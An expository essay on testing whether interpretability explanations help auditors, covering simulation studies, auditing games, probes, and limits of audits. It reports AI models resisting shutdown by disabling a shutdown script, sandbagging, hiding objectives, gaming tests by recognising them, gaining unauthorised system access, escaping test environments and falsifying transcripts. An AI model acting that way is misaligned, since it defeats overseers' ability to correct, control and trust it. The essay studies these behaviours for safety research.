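An explanation can score well on faithfulness and still not help an auditor, since it may be too long to follow or may leave out what the auditor wants to know. Researchers can test usefulness directly by giving people a task, such as predicting what a model will do or finding a goal that someone has hidden in it, and checking whether they do better with the explanation than without it.

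### Predicting what a model will do

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two tests of prediction. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for a changed version of the input.

These tests need careful design, because people can often predict a model without understanding it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants study some inputs along with the model's outputs and then predict its outputs for other inputs. The participants next saw explanations for the inputs they had studied, and predicted again. The benefit of the explanations is

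accuracy after seeing explanations − accuracy before

Participants never saw explanations for the test inputs, since an explanation such as "the word 'dull' made this review negative" would reveal the model's output. They also had to predict every output, because if they could skip inputs, an explanation that covers only a few odd cases could have scored well.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the test between inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong. If a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative is right 90% of the time, someone who knows nothing about it can predict 90% of its outputs just by working out the right answers. On a balanced test, the same strategy scores 50%.

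One study tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. How highly participants rated an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them, so asking people whether they find an explanation useful can't replace testing whether it helps them.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let participants alter a text and watch how the model's prediction and the explanation changed. Their later predictions were still only slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't improve them. This was true even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which many researchers consider interpretable by nature. Both studies tested brief explanations of the kind a user might see, so they are weak evidence about what an expert could do with a circuit.

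More recent studies test explanations that language models write themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) summarises several. In one, explanations helped people more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. In others, a model's step-by-step reasoning was much more useful for predicting its answers on altered inputs than a list of the words that had influenced it.

Researchers now often replace the human participants with a second language model, called a simulator. This is cheaper, but the simulator can make its predictions without using the explanation, a problem identified in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. For example, a capable model that has to predict another model's answer to a history question may answer the question itself and predict that the other model will give the same answer. It would then score well whatever the explanation contained.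 A researcher can check for this by swapping in explanations that belong to other inputs. If the score hardly falls, the simulator wasn't using the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human participants and language models as judges, so the two can be compared.

Even a well-run simulation test measures an explanation's usefulness and not its truth, because a mistaken account of a mechanism can still predict the model's outputs. A better test of a claim about a mechanism is to have people predict what happens when someone removes a component.

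### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a secret in a model and other teams try to find it. The organisers therefore know the right answer, which they never do when they audit an ordinarily trained model.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting the reward models' flaws, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and didn't find it.

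This doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that a small part of that data was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to elaborate ways of searching the data by meaning. If a model developed a goal by itself during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find. Without the training data, AI agents using natural language autoencoders usually missed the same kind of planted motive.

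The game also tested teams only on a model with a secret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) added harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team trained five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Tests of behaviour failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging.

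An auditing game that includes harmless models measures false alarms as well as missed secrets. If every model in the game had a secret, an auditor who accused every model of hiding something would get a perfect score.

### Judging methods by tasks and simple baselines

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its criticism of the auditing game in December 2025 as part of a broader argument about how to judge research. The team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It was disappointed with progress toward that goal, including its own, and now recommends what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

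In this approach, a researcher starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. The researcher then picks a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal on a current model. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. The task can also be to test a prediction. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

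The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. To suppress this recognition, Anthropic's researchers built a vector from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

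The researchers exposed a fault in the tests even though they understood very little of what the model was computing. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this but thinks researchers should check for it.

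Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and change the prompt, without examining the model's internals. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving a series of maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clarification, so the same explanation may not cover every model.

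The team no longer thinks evidence from inside a model is inherently more rigorous. It considers "steering with this vector makes blackmail more common" better evidence than "this feature affects the output and seems to represent awareness of a test", because anyone can check the first claim without accepting the researcher's interpretation of a feature.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

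The team had already used this approach on sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 researching. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect prompts from users who want to do harm. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation and so might have more chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

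The probes were trained on activations from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for 4,046 prompts, then tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts contained harmful text but made an innocent request, such as repeating the text in capital letters, so a probe that only detected dangerous words would get them wrong.

The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on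 conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations that an autoencoder had rebuilt. These probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, which showed mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

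The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that seemed to respond to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team fixed this before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe and so made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could identify such flaws about as well.

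These experiments don't show why the autoencoders did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right ones. Smith and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from one task. They stopped prioritising research on autoencoders because other groups had found similar results, and because a real breakthrough should have made it easier to find tasks where autoencoders beat simple methods. They still recommend autoencoders for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

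*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations, a common measure of progress, may be a poor proxy for how well it performs on the tasks people care about.

### The case for seeking full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, argues that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully. He compares simple tests of behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields only a little information, and the overall picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. The difference matters most for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

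Gao also argues that someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again, while someone who knows why the fix works may foresee the failure. Future AI may differ greatly from current models, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

Gao also thinks ambitious research can measure its progress. The circuit for finding the indirect object in GPT-2 uses more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues have since trained new models that lack most connections, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used slightly stricter ablations. But they built these models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could find equally simple circuits in an existing model. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on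 the strictest measures available.

One reader replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't solve this, since to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong.

Another reader defended Gao by arguing that developers who train a model until a detector stops flagging it may be rewarding the model for hiding the problem. Developers who understood the cause could correct it directly. Google DeepMind recognises a similar danger in its own approach. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now", which could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways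 in which the proxy task and the real goal could differ. For Joshi and colleagues, that means asking which internal explanations would pass the proxy task but fail the real goal.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different criticism. It argues that if researchers judge resource-intensive interpretability methods only against less demanding methods that ignore the model's internals, only the research that wins the comparison will continue, whether or not it has helped anyone understand a model. A reader of Google DeepMind's post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their discoveries would be useful for.

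Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should pursue undirected basic science, and calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several". It would also welcome a highly complex method that verifiably succeeds at an important task. So in practice the two sides disagree mostly about how to divide the field's effort. The pragmatic approach is more convincing when a current model shows the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did. It is less useful for dangers that no current model shows, because researchers have nothing to build a proxy task from. In such cases the team usually advises waiting for more capable models, which is reasonable only if those models show some warning signs before they do serious harm.

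### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. The team had mainly been trying to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Some of the monitors it uses in production are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but Anthropic's team says these tools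 are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Another reason is to investigate incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' self-serving reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

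Such an investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey puts it. A model that attacks a real system because it believes the system is simulated has a different fault from one that believes the system is real. The UK institute reported in October 2026 that the rate of attacks didn't fall when it replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was invented, but the model may not have believed what it was told. Its activations could help settle this, if investigators have a reliable way to read them.

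Investigators without access to a model's internals have to rely on what the model wrote. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. METR also could not run the main model again.

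Internal evidence is easier to use in an investigation than in routine monitoring. Investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly when, so they can examine a few moments closely, compare several methods and test their explanation by intervening on the model. A monitor has to search a huge number of ordinary conversations for a problem that may not be there, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

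### Finding a harmful mechanism and showing that none exists

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Henry (2026) quotes this remark in *Whatever the Odds* and concludes that reading a model's internals should be one layer of defence among several.

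An invented example shows why the two results differ so much in value. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden harmful goal, and an audit wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the probability of a hidden harmful goal after each result, for a weak audit and a strong one.

| Share of hidden goals the audit detects | Probability of a hidden goal after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
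|---|---|---|
| 15% | 62.5% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 1.1% |

The probability was 10% before the audit. An alarm from the weak audit raises it to 62.5%, because 15 of the 24 alarms are correct. If the weak audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to 8.7%. A weak audit can therefore lead to an important discovery, but it offers hardly any reassurance when it finds nothing.

The auditor can also follow up an alarm, because it points to a particular feature or circuit. The auditor can ablate that component, check whether the harmful behaviour changes, and repeat the analysis on a null model. When an audit finds nothing, there is no component to examine. Repeating the audit helps only if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons, and a method that can't represent a certain kind of goal will miss it every time.

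An auditor needs only one example to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, but to show that it doesn't, the auditor has to cover every part of the model and every situation in which the mechanism might become active. A model that behaves well on every test may have recognised that it was being tested, which is why the 0% for Sonnet 4.5 was misleading.

Before holding back a model because of a suspected mechanism, a developer could reasonably require that a second team can reproduce the finding, that intervening on the mechanism changes the harmful behaviour, and that no harmless explanation fits equally well. Gemini's apparent resistance to being shut down would have failed the last condition. The developer doesn't need to understand the rest of the model, and holding a model back by mistake usually results in a delay.

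A developer that justifies releasing a model by claiming it contains no harmful mechanism needs much more evidence. It would have to specify what it searched for and measure how often its methods find such mechanisms in models that a skilled opponent has built to defeat those methods. It would also need a reason to think that mechanisms that arise in ordinary training are no harder to find than planted ones, and that the search covered every part of the model that matters. For the rarest failures, it would need something like the Alignment Research Center's methods for estimating their probability from the model's weights, which don't yet work for trained language models.

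Nobody can currently meet these requirements for a large model. A developer may still have good reasons to release one, such as strict limits on what the model can do or evidence that it can't cause a catastrophe. An audit that finds no problems can strengthen the case for release a little, in proportion to the method's measured detection rate, but the case shouldn't depend on it.

### What a person affected by a decision is owed

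When an automated system refuses someone a loan or a contract, they need to know why and whether they can challenge the decision. They don't need a complete account of the system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a standard for such explanations by giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated system alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

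The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that its trade secrets protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

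A second Austrian court had to decide exactly what the company should hand over, and appointed an expert. The expert's list of what to disclose included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

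The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The company can do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to suffice. In its press release, the court said the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

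For example, an applicant might learn that the system would have approved the contract if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. This answers one of Woodward's what-if questions, and someone can often find such an answer by rerunning the system with different data, without knowing anything about its circuits. A safety auditor would have little use for this explanation because it covers only one decision about one person. A complete list of the system's weights might help the auditor, but the applicant couldn't use it.

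A simple explanation can still be false, and the applicant can't check it without the details that the company wants to keep secret. According to a commentary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Court's ruling means that the company must give those details to the data protection authority or a court even if they are trade secrets, and that body then weighs the interests of both sides. The applicant receives an explanation she can understand, and an authority with access to the formula can check whether it is true.
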